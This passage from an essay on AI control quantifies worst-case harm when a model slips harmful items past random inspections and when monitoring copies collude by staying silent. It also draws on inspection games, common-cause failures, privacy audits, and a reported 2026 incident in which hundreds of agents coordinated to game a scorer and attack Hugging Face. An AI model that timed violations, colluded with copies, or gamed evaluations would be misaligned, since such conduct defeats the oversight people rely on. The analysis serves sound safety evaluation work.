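No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the individual violates. She then starts inspecting, so the individual complies, and she stops again. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability q, the individual's expected payoff from violating is −q + 2(1 − q), which equals the payoff of 0 from complying when q = 2/3. If the individual violates with probability p, the inspector's expected payoff is 2p − 1 from inspecting and −2p from not inspecting, and these are equal when p = 1/4.

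The violation rate of 1/4 therefore depends on the inspector's payoffs. If the individual's penalty doubles from 1 to 2, the inspection rate falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but the violation rate stays at 1/4. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report that the political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about criminal penalties.

Now suppose a developer builds a 10% inspection rate into her software, which commits her to that rate even if violations become common. The individual's expected payoff is −0.1 + 1.8, or 1.7, for violating and zero for complying, so the best response is to violate every time. The inspector loses two units for each undetected violation, so her expected loss is 1.8 units per round. An evaluator who used the equilibrium violation rate of 1/4 would report 0.45.

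An inspector can also benefit from commitment, which means announcing a strategy and then sticking to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that this idea applies naturally to inspections, and von Stengel works out what it changes in his recursive games. The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation, and the violator sees whether the inspector inspects in the first period. If the violation succeeds, the violator gains one unit and the inspector loses one. If she catches it, the violator loses one unit and she still loses half a unit, because her inspections failed to deter it.

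Without commitment, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the violator violates in that period with probability 2/3, and her expected loss is 2/3. With commitment, she inspects with the same probability, but the violator waits until the second period. If she has already used her inspection, which happens one time in three, it then violates. Otherwise it complies, because it knows that she can still inspect. Her expected loss falls to 1/3, while the violator's expected gain is 1/3 in both versions.

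Von Stengel proves that, in general, the violator complies as long as any inspections remain and then violates in every remaining period. In the example with 100 periods and ten inspections, an average of 90/11 periods follow the last inspection, so the inspector again loses about 8.2 units, but this time all ten of her inspections find nothing. This strategy requires the violator to count the inspections as they happen. The model in the batch example can't do that, because the inspector opens nothing until the batch is complete.

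### Why the attacker's aim is the defender's loss

The literature on commitment is mostly about deterrence. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee who knows the inspector's procedures in advance will follow the rules. A state that has signed a treaty would plausibly rather gain nothing than be exposed, but it is much harder to say what an AI model would want to avoid.

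In the two-period game, the violator is indifferent between violating at once and waiting. Von Stengel assumes it waits, since the inspector could make waiting the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. But an attacker who wants only to maximize the inspector's loss would violate at once. She would catch it one time in three and lose half a unit, and would lose a full unit the other two times, for an expected loss of 5/6. Inspecting slightly more often would barely change this, because such an attacker doesn't care about the penalty. An evaluator who reported 1/3 as the upper bound would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

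The same thing can happen in the batch example. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the model dislikes discovery as much as it likes 7.5 units of damage. It then maximises

m(0.9)^m − 7.5[1 − (0.9)^m],

which is largest at two harmful items. She reports 1.62 units, which is under the developer's limit of two, and the developer deploys the model. If she had set the dislike at nine units or more, the model would have had nothing to gain from attacking and she would have reported zero. A model that is indifferent to discovery can do 3.49 units against the same safeguards.

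If the evaluator assumes the attacker is trying to maximise the defender's loss, the maximum she calculates is at least as large as the damage from any policy the assumptions allow, whatever the model's actual goal. If she maximises some other objective and then calculates the damage, her result applies only to one particular policy, and a more harmful one may exist.

The loss also has to be the damage, not the inspector's score. In the game from Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector earns a point for each violation she catches. If she could commit to a rate, she would do best to inspect just under two-thirds of the time and let the individual violate every time. Her average payoff would then be close to zero, whereas she would lose about 2/3 by deterring every violation. That scoring may suit an office funded by fines. Dahan and colleagues also give their defender a point per detected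 attack, but they show that the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game over undetected attacks. The defender doesn't control the number of attacks, so the plan that detects the most also misses the fewest.

### How much slack full knowledge adds

Strictly, 3.49 contains no slack, even though a real attacker is unlikely to know the inspection rate exactly and optimise against it perfectly. A model with no information about the inspector can still put nine harmful items in a batch, and knowing the rate only helps it find that policy.

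An ill-informed attacker would probably do less harm, but one whose estimate of d is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still does about 70% of the maximum or more. If the model's estimate is 0.2, it writes four or five harmful items and does between 2.62 and 2.95 units of harm. If its estimate is 0.05, it writes 19 or 20 and does between 2.43 and 2.57.

If an inspector always opens exactly ten items, chosen at random, and the model knows she has time for ten, the minimax theorem removes even this difference. The model can place nine harmful items at random and expect 3.34 units whichever ten she opens, and knowing more about her odds would not raise that figure. The worst case is a little lower than 3.49 because the number of items she opens no longer varies. When it does vary, the model gains more from lightly inspected batches than it loses from heavily inspected ones.

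This is also a reason not to vary the rate to confuse the attacker. Suppose the inspector flips a coin before each batch and opens either 5% or 15% of the items, which is the same amount of work on average as always opening 10%. Following Shannon, the evaluator treats the coin flip as part of the key, so the attacker knows the two rates but not which one applies. The chance that m harmful items all get through is the average of 0.95^m and 0.85^m. The best attack is 14 harmful items, which does 4.13 units of harm on average, almost a fifth more than the worst case at a fixed 10%.

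Slack appears when the assumptions let the attacker respond to something it cannot observe. If the draw is secret but the evaluator assumes that the model can see it, she gets an upper bound of about 90 units when the true worst case is 3.49, so almost all of the bound is slack. If she isn't sure that the draw is secret, 90 may be the right figure, and protecting the draw better will lower it more than any argument about what the model is likely to know.

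Even a tight upper bound isn't a forecast. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of verification, notes that in practice the parties being inspected behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The calculation would give 3.49 even for a model that had no wish to do harm and so would do no deliberate damage.

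## Assuming that copies of a model cooperate perfectly

With the inspector's random checks, the worst case is 3.49 units per batch, and the developer accepts at most two. She could pay for more human inspection, but it would be cheaper to have a second copy of the model review every item and send anything suspicious to the inspector, who reads it and withdraws the batch if the item is harmful. Suppose that in tests this copy flags 80% of harmful items when it tries.

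How much the second reviewer helps depends on what the evaluator assumes about its mistakes. She can assume that they are unrelated to the inspector's, that they overlap with the inspector's as much as possible, or that the copy is on the author's side and stays silent on purpose. The last two are easy to confuse because the reviewers fail together in both, but in the batch example the worst case is more than 17 times as large under deliberate silence as under maximum overlap.

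### One reviewer, three worst cases

A harmful item escapes the inspector with probability 0.9 and the copy with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, it escapes both with probability 0.18, and the expected damage from m harmful items is m(0.18)^m. The attacker does best with only one harmful item, which does 0.18 units of expected damage, because a second makes discovery too likely.

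If the errors overlap, the evaluator can use the fact that two events can't both happen more often than the rarer one does:

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

This is the upper Fréchet bound. Here it is min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.20, the chance that an item escapes both reviewers if the inspector skips everything the copy misses. The attacker again does best with one harmful item, and the worst case is 0.20 units.

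Under perfect cooperation, the copy flags nothing. Only the inspector's random checks remain, so the worst case returns to 3.49 units, and the developer can lower it only by adding more human inspection.

The evaluator may also want something in between. If the copy cooperates on a whole batch with probability one half and otherwise reviews honestly, the expected damage is

½ × m(0.9)^m + ½ × m(0.18)^m.

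The total damage is largest, at about 1.74, when a batch contains nine or ten harmful items. Such a batch almost never gets past an honest copy, so nearly all the damage comes from the half of the batches that honest copies don't review.

| Assumption about the copy | Chance that one harmful item escapes both reviewers | Most damaging number of harmful items | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18% | 1 | 0.18 |
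| Errors overlap as much as possible | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cooperates on half of all batches | 54% on average | 9 or 10 | 1.74 |
| Perfect cooperation | 90% | 9 or 10 | 3.49 |

The developer's limit of two units corresponds to a cooperation probability of about 57%. To deploy the model, she would only have to show that the copy cooperates on fewer than 57% of batches. That is much weaker than claiming it never cooperates, but she still needs evidence for it.

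### When the measured error rate still applies

The figures of 0.18 and 0.20 both rely on the measured flag rate of 80%. Assuming maximal overlap changes only which harmful items the copy misses. The copy still misses one in five, so a single harmful item can't get through more than 20% of the time.

If we assume perfect cooperation, we can't use the measured 80% catch rate, because it describes a copy that is trying. A copy that has decided to stay silent has a miss rate of 1, so the Fréchet bound becomes min(0.9, 1) = 0.9. This substitution accounts for the whole increase from 0.20 to 3.49. The inspector's 0.9 still applies because it comes from her own random draw, which the model can't influence.

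Discarding the measured rate makes sense if the copy can tell a test from real use, since it could then flag 80% of the harmful items in the test and none in real use. If it can't, the rate should also hold in real use, and much of the 3.49 is slack.

Assuming maximal overlap also makes the bound a little looser than necessary here. The inspector draws her items secretly after the batch is finished, so her misses can't line up with the copy's. The figure of 0.18 is correct if the copy's misses are independent across items.

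That condition matters because the Fréchet calculation above considers one item at a time. Suppose the copy catches every harmful item in 80% of batches and none in the other 20%, perhaps because it doesn't understand some subjects. Its average flag rate is still 80%. But an author who puts nine harmful items in each batch does 0.2 × 3.49, or about 0.70 units, even though the copy is honestly trying to catch them. An evaluator who reports 0.20 therefore has to check whether the misses cluster.

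The worst case also depends on how clustered the copy's cooperation is. If the copy decides separately for each item and cooperates with probability one half, an item escapes both reviewers with probability 0.54. The worst case is then two harmful items and 0.58 units. That is a third as large as the worst case when the copy cooperates on half of all batches, even though the copy flags 40% of harmful items on average in both cases.

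### Pumps with a common weakness

When reliability engineers install a backup, they have to decide how likely they think it is to fail along with the original. A nuclear plant may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but both may have the same design flaw or careless maintenance crew. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls failures that share a root cause "common cause failures."

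The simplest way to put a number on them is the beta factor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, explains in its risk assessment handbook that this model splits a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures of that component alone. The second covers failures that take out the whole group at once. If each pump fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1, both fail together with probability

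0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

which is about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give. A third identical pump barely helps, because the shared part stays at 0.001 however many pumps the plant buys.

Setting β to 0 makes failures independent, and setting it to 1 gives the maximal overlap of the Fréchet bound. Each pump's own failure rate is 1% in both cases, so no value of β can represent copies that cooperate by passing tests and then deliberately failing in an emergency.

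When engineers have enough data, they estimate the overlap from past failures. The NRC's models use a more detailed version with alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events in a group that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The beta factor is still useful when data are scarce.

After one pump fails, the plant's operator may test the other and find that it works. The NRC doesn't let analysts lower the estimated risk of a common cause on this evidence. A shared failure is unlikely even after one pump fails, so the analyst would have expected the second pump to work anyway. For similar reasons, an honest review of one batch is weak evidence of whether a copy would cooperate on a later batch.

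The NRC also tries not to assume too much overlap. Some of its models applied the usual factors to equipment in different reactor units at the same site. A preliminary review of 341 common cause failures from 1989 to 2021 suggested that only about 10% involved similar components across units. The NRC concluded that these models overstated the risk, in some cases perhaps significantly, and told analysts to multiply the cross-unit factors by 0.1 until better estimates are available. An evaluator who thinks that assuming perfect cooperation is too pessimistic has no comparable record for AI models.

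### Programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to avoid common causes of failure with N-version programming. Several programmers separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently with a small probability p, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3p².

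In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

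Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs reached the Fréchet bound. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of those tests too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

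The students hadn't cooperated, as far as anyone knows. They found the same parts of the problem difficult and made similar mistakes there. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared mistakes that the researchers examined came from students at both universities.

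Knight and Leveson were careful not to overextend this result. The programs were short, and most of the students had little experience outside their degree programmes. They concluded that independence had failed for this application and that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They didn't conclude that the method is useless, and they suggested that more versions might make up for some of the overlap. Proponents of N-version programming still objected to the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

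Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when those programs must almost never fail. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million runs. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 100 million runs without a joint failure to confirm that the rate is that low.

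### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with N-version programming again. They need to know how much the errors of different models overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models. One pair from different companies agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

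Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes. But for a reviewer that only has to flag harmful items, how often both models fail matters more than whether they make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and both are wrong on four of them, as independence predicts. If they give the same wrong answer on all four, their agreement when both are wrong is 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that divides by every case in which at least one model is wrong, which here would give 4/36, or about 11%.

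Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy, but if errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 65% of the time would be right about 89% of the time.

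At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though a few of those answers may have been lucky guesses. This is encouraging for a developer who uses several models as reviewers, because she can send an item to the inspector if any one of them flags it, rather than following the majority. This produces more false alarms, but it catches everything that at least one reviewer notices, unless all of them deliberately stay silent.

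These measurements help an evaluator decide whether to assume independence or overlap. They don't show how likely cooperation is, because the models were answering exam questions as well as they could. They also compare different models, and two copies of the same model probably share more blind spots.

### How many colluding machines a system can survive

Designers of distributed computer systems plan for deliberate cooperation among faulty machines. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a group of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A machine with a Byzantine fault is the equivalent of a traitor. It may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines, and all the faulty machines may follow a common plan.

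Suppose up to f of n machines are faulty and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. An honest machine that is collecting reports can't wait for more than n − f of them, since the faulty machines may never send theirs. But the missing reports could also come from f honest machines that are merely slow. In that case, f of the reports it has received are from faulty machines and only n − 2f are from honest ones. The honest reports are a majority only if

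n − 2f > f,

so the system needs at least 3f + 1 machines.

With three machines and one traitor, an honest machine can wait for only two reports, and if they disagree it has no way to determine which is false. With four machines it can wait for three reports, at least two of them from honest machines. If someone trustworthy were certain to receive every report, 2f + 1 machines would be enough to tolerate f traitors.

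This assumption is as pessimistic about the faulty machines as assuming that they cooperate perfectly. The designer can still get useful work from the system because she assumes a limit on how many machines are faulty. Such a limit is hard to justify for copies of one model. They all have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so if one copy has a harmful aim, the rest probably do too. If all the copies could be faulty, f could equal n, and adding more copies would never satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1. A developer who uses models from different companies has a better reason to assume a limit, although those models may still make some of the same unintentional mistakes.

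Preventing the copies from communicating may help less than it seems to. Suppose 100 copies each write one item of the batch without any contact, and each makes its item harmful with probability 0.1. An item does damage if it is harmful, if the inspector skips it, and if none of the other 99 items gives the batch away. Each of those 99 gives the batch away only if it is harmful and she opens it, which happens 1% of the time. The expected damage is therefore

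100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.99)^99 ≈ 3.33.

This is 95% of what the copies could do with perfect communication. To achieve this, they need a common aim and the same way of choosing a rate, and copies of one model may well have both. Communication matters much more for harm that takes many different steps.

### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents worked together (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

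The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. Some put their own tasks at risk to run experiments that might help the group. The attack grew out of these projects, and most agents that joined it hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

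One agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours, so an evaluator who assumed that these agents would act independently would have been badly wrong. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the main message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so using two models from the same company didn't prevent cooperation.

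The cooperation probability an evaluator takes from these figures depends on which agents she counts. If she uses 700 out of 1,200, the worst case in the batch example is about 2.03 units, just above the developer's limit. If she uses the 90% rate among established users of the board, it is 3.14 units. The agents that communicated were at most 6% of all those launched, and using 6% gives a worst case of about 0.22 units. Most of the others may never have found the board, so nobody knows whether they would have joined.

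The incident also doesn't show that copies cooperate perfectly. These agents had a shared channel and an obvious common goal, while the assumption of perfect cooperation gives the attacker a common aim in every setting. Their coordination sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and some agents overwrote each other's work. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the behaviour.

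A second reviewer would have been most useful if it had told a person what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. But nobody had asked these agents to review each other's work, and a copy asked to do so might behave differently.

The investigators had to rely on such a reviewer themselves because there were too many transcripts for people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and described malicious behaviour too charitably. They didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they weren't confident that they would have caught it.

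## Whether worst-case bounds hold as attacks improve

The ceilings in the batch example come from arithmetic, and nobody has spent years trying to beat them. Differentially private training and image classification offer a better test, because researchers in both fields have proved limits on what any attacker can do and have also kept attacking the same kinds of system. Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about individual people in its training data. In image classification, some defences have certificates like the one from Raghunathan and colleagues, while others have only survived attacks. Both fields have had large gaps between the best attack and the proved limit. Some of those gaps turned out to exist because the attacks were weak, and others because the proved limit was looser than it needed to be.

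### What epsilon limits

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. Someone who studies the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so whether that person was a patient. Differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which makes some random choices. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

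Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss, not the pixel changes it stood for earlier. Smaller values mean more privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, typically around 1 in 100,000.

Ignoring δ, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it when ε = 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8. An attacker who wrongly labels one in 10,000 non-patients as a patient can therefore correctly identify at most 0.03% of the real patients at ε = 1, but up to about 30% at ε = 8.

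Models with this guarantee are usually trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training changes the model in many small steps. At each step, it computes a gradient for every example in a batch. The gradient is the direction of change that would most improve the model's answer on that example. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, so no single example can move the model far. It then adds enough random noise to make a movement of that size hard to detect.

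Researchers prove the limit for a very strong attacker. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that sees the model after every step, can insert a gradient of its choice, and knows everything about the training except the noise and the random selection of batches. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the random draws as the secret key. Most real attackers would see only the finished model.

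### How an audit turns errors into a lower bound

An audit plays the attacker. The auditor picks a canary, which is a record whose presence should be easy to detect, and trains many models with it and many without. An attack then guesses, for each model, whether the canary was in the training data. Let α be the share of models without the canary that the attack wrongly flags, and β the share of models with it that the attack misses. Differential privacy implies that these can't both be very small:

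α + e^ε × β ≥ 1 − δ.

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − α)/β],

and the same holds with α and β exchanged. The auditor has only estimates of the two error rates, so she puts in the upper end of a confidence interval for each. The result is a lower bound on the true ε, at the chosen level of confidence. If it comes out above the proved limit, the software doesn't do what the proof says.

Correcting for uncertainty can greatly reduce the ε that an audit yields. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited models with a proved limit of 4 on ε, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simplest attack flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the extra photograph and 0.2% of those trained without it. If these rates were exact, their ratio of 8.5 would correspond to an ε of about 2.1. After allowing for the uncertainty in 1,000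 trials, the researchers could report only 0.31.

Even with a perfect attack, the audit could not have reported more than 5.60, because after 1,000 trials without a mistake, each true error rate could still be almost 0.4%. By the same arithmetic, reporting 8 would take about 11,000 trials without a mistake, and each trial requires training a model.

An audited figure far below the limit therefore has two possible explanations, as the 2021 paper points out. The limit may be too pessimistic, or the attack may be too weak. (A third, which is easy to overlook, is that the attack was fine but the auditor ran too few trials.)

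### How the audits caught up

Nasr and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2021 by building six attackers of increasing power, from one that could only query the finished model to one that saw every training step, inserted its own gradients and chose the rest of the training data. The audited figure for the strongest attacker matched the proved limit. That attacker chose an empty dataset, so the model trained either on nothing or on the canary alone. Nobody would deploy such a model, but the proof has to cover it, so a better proof can lower the limit only if it assumes a less powerful attacker.

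When the researchers used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, their audit of a model with a proved limit of 8 found less than 1, even though the attacker could still see every step and insert gradients. Two years later, on the same dataset with the same limit, existing methods reached about 5 and a new method reached 7.1, so the earlier result had not shown that most of the 8 was slack.

The jump from 5 to 7.1 didn't come from a more damaging attack. In the 2023 experiments, Nasr and colleagues ran one kind of attack and converted its errors into a lower bound in several ways. These are their figures for one of the CIFAR-10 networks:

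| What the auditor assumes about the mechanism | Interval for the error rates | Audited ε (proved limit 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general definition | Clopper–Pearson | 3.63 |
| Only the general definition | Bayesian | 5.07 |
| The known shape of DP-SGD's noise | Clopper–Pearson | 5.80 |
| The known shape of DP-SGD's noise | Bayesian | 7.09 |

Clopper–Pearson is a standard, cautious confidence interval. The Bayesian interval is narrower, but it expresses uncertainty differently, and the researchers say it's unclear whether the older Bayesian method gives a statistically sound lower bound.

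The larger gain came from using the shape of the noise. The general definition depends on very rare outcomes, which an auditor may need millions of trials to see. But if she knows that measurements follow a bell curve, she can estimate its centre and width from common outcomes and then calculate how often the rare ones occur. In a test on the worst-case dataset, this approach came close to the proved limit with 1,000 observations, while the older approach needed 100 million.

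The early gap therefore came mostly from weak audits rather than slack in the bound. Weak attacks were only part of the problem, because some of the missing ε was already in the attack's results and the auditors couldn't extract it. An evaluator with a good red team but too few trials could have the same problem.

Better proofs, rather than attacks, closed some of the gaps in this field. DP-SGD takes thousands of steps, and the simplest way to bound the privacy loss of a whole run is to add up the loss from each step. For an accurate network, this gives an ε above 10,000, which is too high to be a meaningful privacy guarantee. Sharper proofs later brought the bound below 10 for the same algorithm, so nearly all of the original figure was slack. No attack can raise a sound bound, though a better proof can lower it.

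### Attackers who see only the finished model

A developer who keeps the intermediate models secret might hope that her true ε is well below the limit. Early audits that used only the finished model found very little leakage, which encouraged this hope.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much higher figures than those audits by choosing the starting values of the model's parameters to make the canary stand out. The proof of the limit holds for any starting values, but earlier auditors had drawn them at random. With a proved limit of 10, the audited figure rose from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It is fairly realistic to assume that an attacker could choose the starting values, since developers often start from a model that someone else has trained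 on public data.

The remaining gap could still come from either weak attacks or slack in the proved limit. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) found some of both in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker fixes a sequence of gradients before training starts and sees only the finished model. If the attacker's gradient enters at every step, the audit matches the proved limit, so hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy. If it enters only at some steps, the result depends on batch size relative to the noise. With large batches, an attacker who can also shape the rest of the training problem still reaches the limit. With small batches, there is strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy, and therefore that the standard limit has slack for this attacker.

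These results come from attackers with unusual powers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers and concluded that audits are still far from the limit when the attacker can only plant one ordinary example and look at the finished model. The only exception they found for DP-SGD involved simple logistic regression models. Nobody knows how much the limit overstates what this kind of attacker, the kind a hospital would most plausibly face, could learn.

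### A method that passes the audits

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues note that audits of DP-SGD now come within about 30% of the proved limit under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. They try to improve the audited figure directly by adding a filter to training. In their main experiments, the filter drops the five examples with the largest gradients in each class after every pass through the data. By the end of training, it has removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

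The filter does not change the proved limit. An example's score depends only on that example and on the current model, which is already private. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one has an extra record, and the filter drops the five highest-scoring records from each. If the extra record is not among the top five, both datasets lose the same records. If it is, the filter drops it, and its dataset keeps one record that the other loses. Either way, the datasets still differ by one record, so the original proof still applies at the next step.

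The audited figure changed a great deal. With a blank picture as the canary, it fell to about 0 for the MNIST network and for the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, at almost every proved limit from 2 to 10. Three other kinds of canary gave these results with a limit of 10:

| Canary | Dataset | Audited ε without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered picture | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
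| Slightly altered picture | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Picture built from rare features | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Picture built from rare features | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter did not always help. In three settings the audited figure rose, perhaps by chance, since each audit used only 400 models. The unfiltered figures are far from 10. They come from the restricted attacker who plants an example and sees the finished model, so they fit the 2025 survey better than the 30% figure.

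The filtered models may be much more private than models trained with ordinary DP-SGD, but the audits can't establish that, or that their ε is about zero. Auditors use unusual records as canaries because these are the easiest to detect, so a filter that removes unusual records will tend to remove the canaries. The filter does protect records that resemble the canaries, but ε covers every possible record, including any that the filter keeps and the model memorises. If such records exist and no auditor has thought of them, the audit will still return zero. Modi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their result reveals a blind spot in current audits unless the true ε is smaller than the theory predicts.

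The auditors lack a positive control. They developed almost all of their attacks against DP-SGD, and they don't know how often these attacks would succeed against a filtered model that does leak.

Modi and colleagues looked for such leaks by searching for a canary that would avoid the filter, but the filter removed every candidate long before training ended. They also considered an attacker more powerful than the setting allows, who could plant hundreds of gradients directly and knew how the filter was configured. The filter failed against this attacker, and in one experiment it made the leak considerably worse.

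One older defence had no proof, but its designers reported that it protected training data. Other researchers then designed an attack specifically for it. When Modi and colleagues repeated that attack, it identified 28.5% of the planted records while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Against their own filter, it identified just under 1%, which is encouraging, but nobody had designed the attack with that filter in mind.

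For the filter with a proved limit of 10, known realistic attacks find little or nothing, and no attack on a single record can ever exceed 10. Both figures are correct, but a developer who needs one that will stay correct as attacks improve has to use 10.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A proved limit of 10 is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. Developers accept limits like this because stronger ones make the model less accurate. According to Modi and colleagues, the best privately trained models classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at an ε of about 1, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. Without privacy, the best models exceed 99%. The private figures come from work published in 2021 and 2022, so better results may now exist. In the 2026 experiments, which used less computing power than the record attempts, the larger network reached 53% at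 a limit of 2 and 71% at a limit of 10.

Starting from a model trained on public data reduces the loss, often by a lot, when suitable data exist. The filter itself lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of the 25 settings that Modi and colleagues tried, and by between four and five points in the other.

These drawbacks explain why people have wanted the limit to be loose. The 2021 paper by Nasr and colleagues mentions language models that were trained with an ε of 100,000 because tests suggested they were safe in practice, even though an ε that large guarantees almost nothing. If the limit had been very loose for every attacker, developers could have used less noise and waited for theorists to prove a tighter limit. Since it is tight for the strongest attacker, developers can get more accuracy for the same guarantee only by justifying the assumption that the attacker can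 see or do less.

Sometimes the developer can make the weaker assumption true. Modi and colleagues point out that whoever trains the model can compute the gradients herself and keep the intermediate models private, so she knows that attackers can't control the gradients or see those models.

### Certified and tested classifiers

Research on image classifiers reports the same two kinds of figure. Tested accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after the best available attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no permitted change can produce a wrong label. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the tested accuracy.

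Defences that did well in tests have often failed against later attacks. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Researchers then began to try adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more, even though their designers had attempted this kind of test. By the time designers finish a defence, they have probably run out of ideas for attacking it.

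Certificates don't fail in this way, but they can be very loose. Raghunathan and colleagues certified a ceiling of 35% on the error rate, but the attack they tried produced only about 15%. *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, published later in 2018 by the same three researchers, used a sharper proof to lower the ceiling for the same network to about 20%. At least 15 of the original 20 percentage points between attack and certificate therefore came from the looseness of the first proof, not from a weak attack, as one might have expected from privacy audits.

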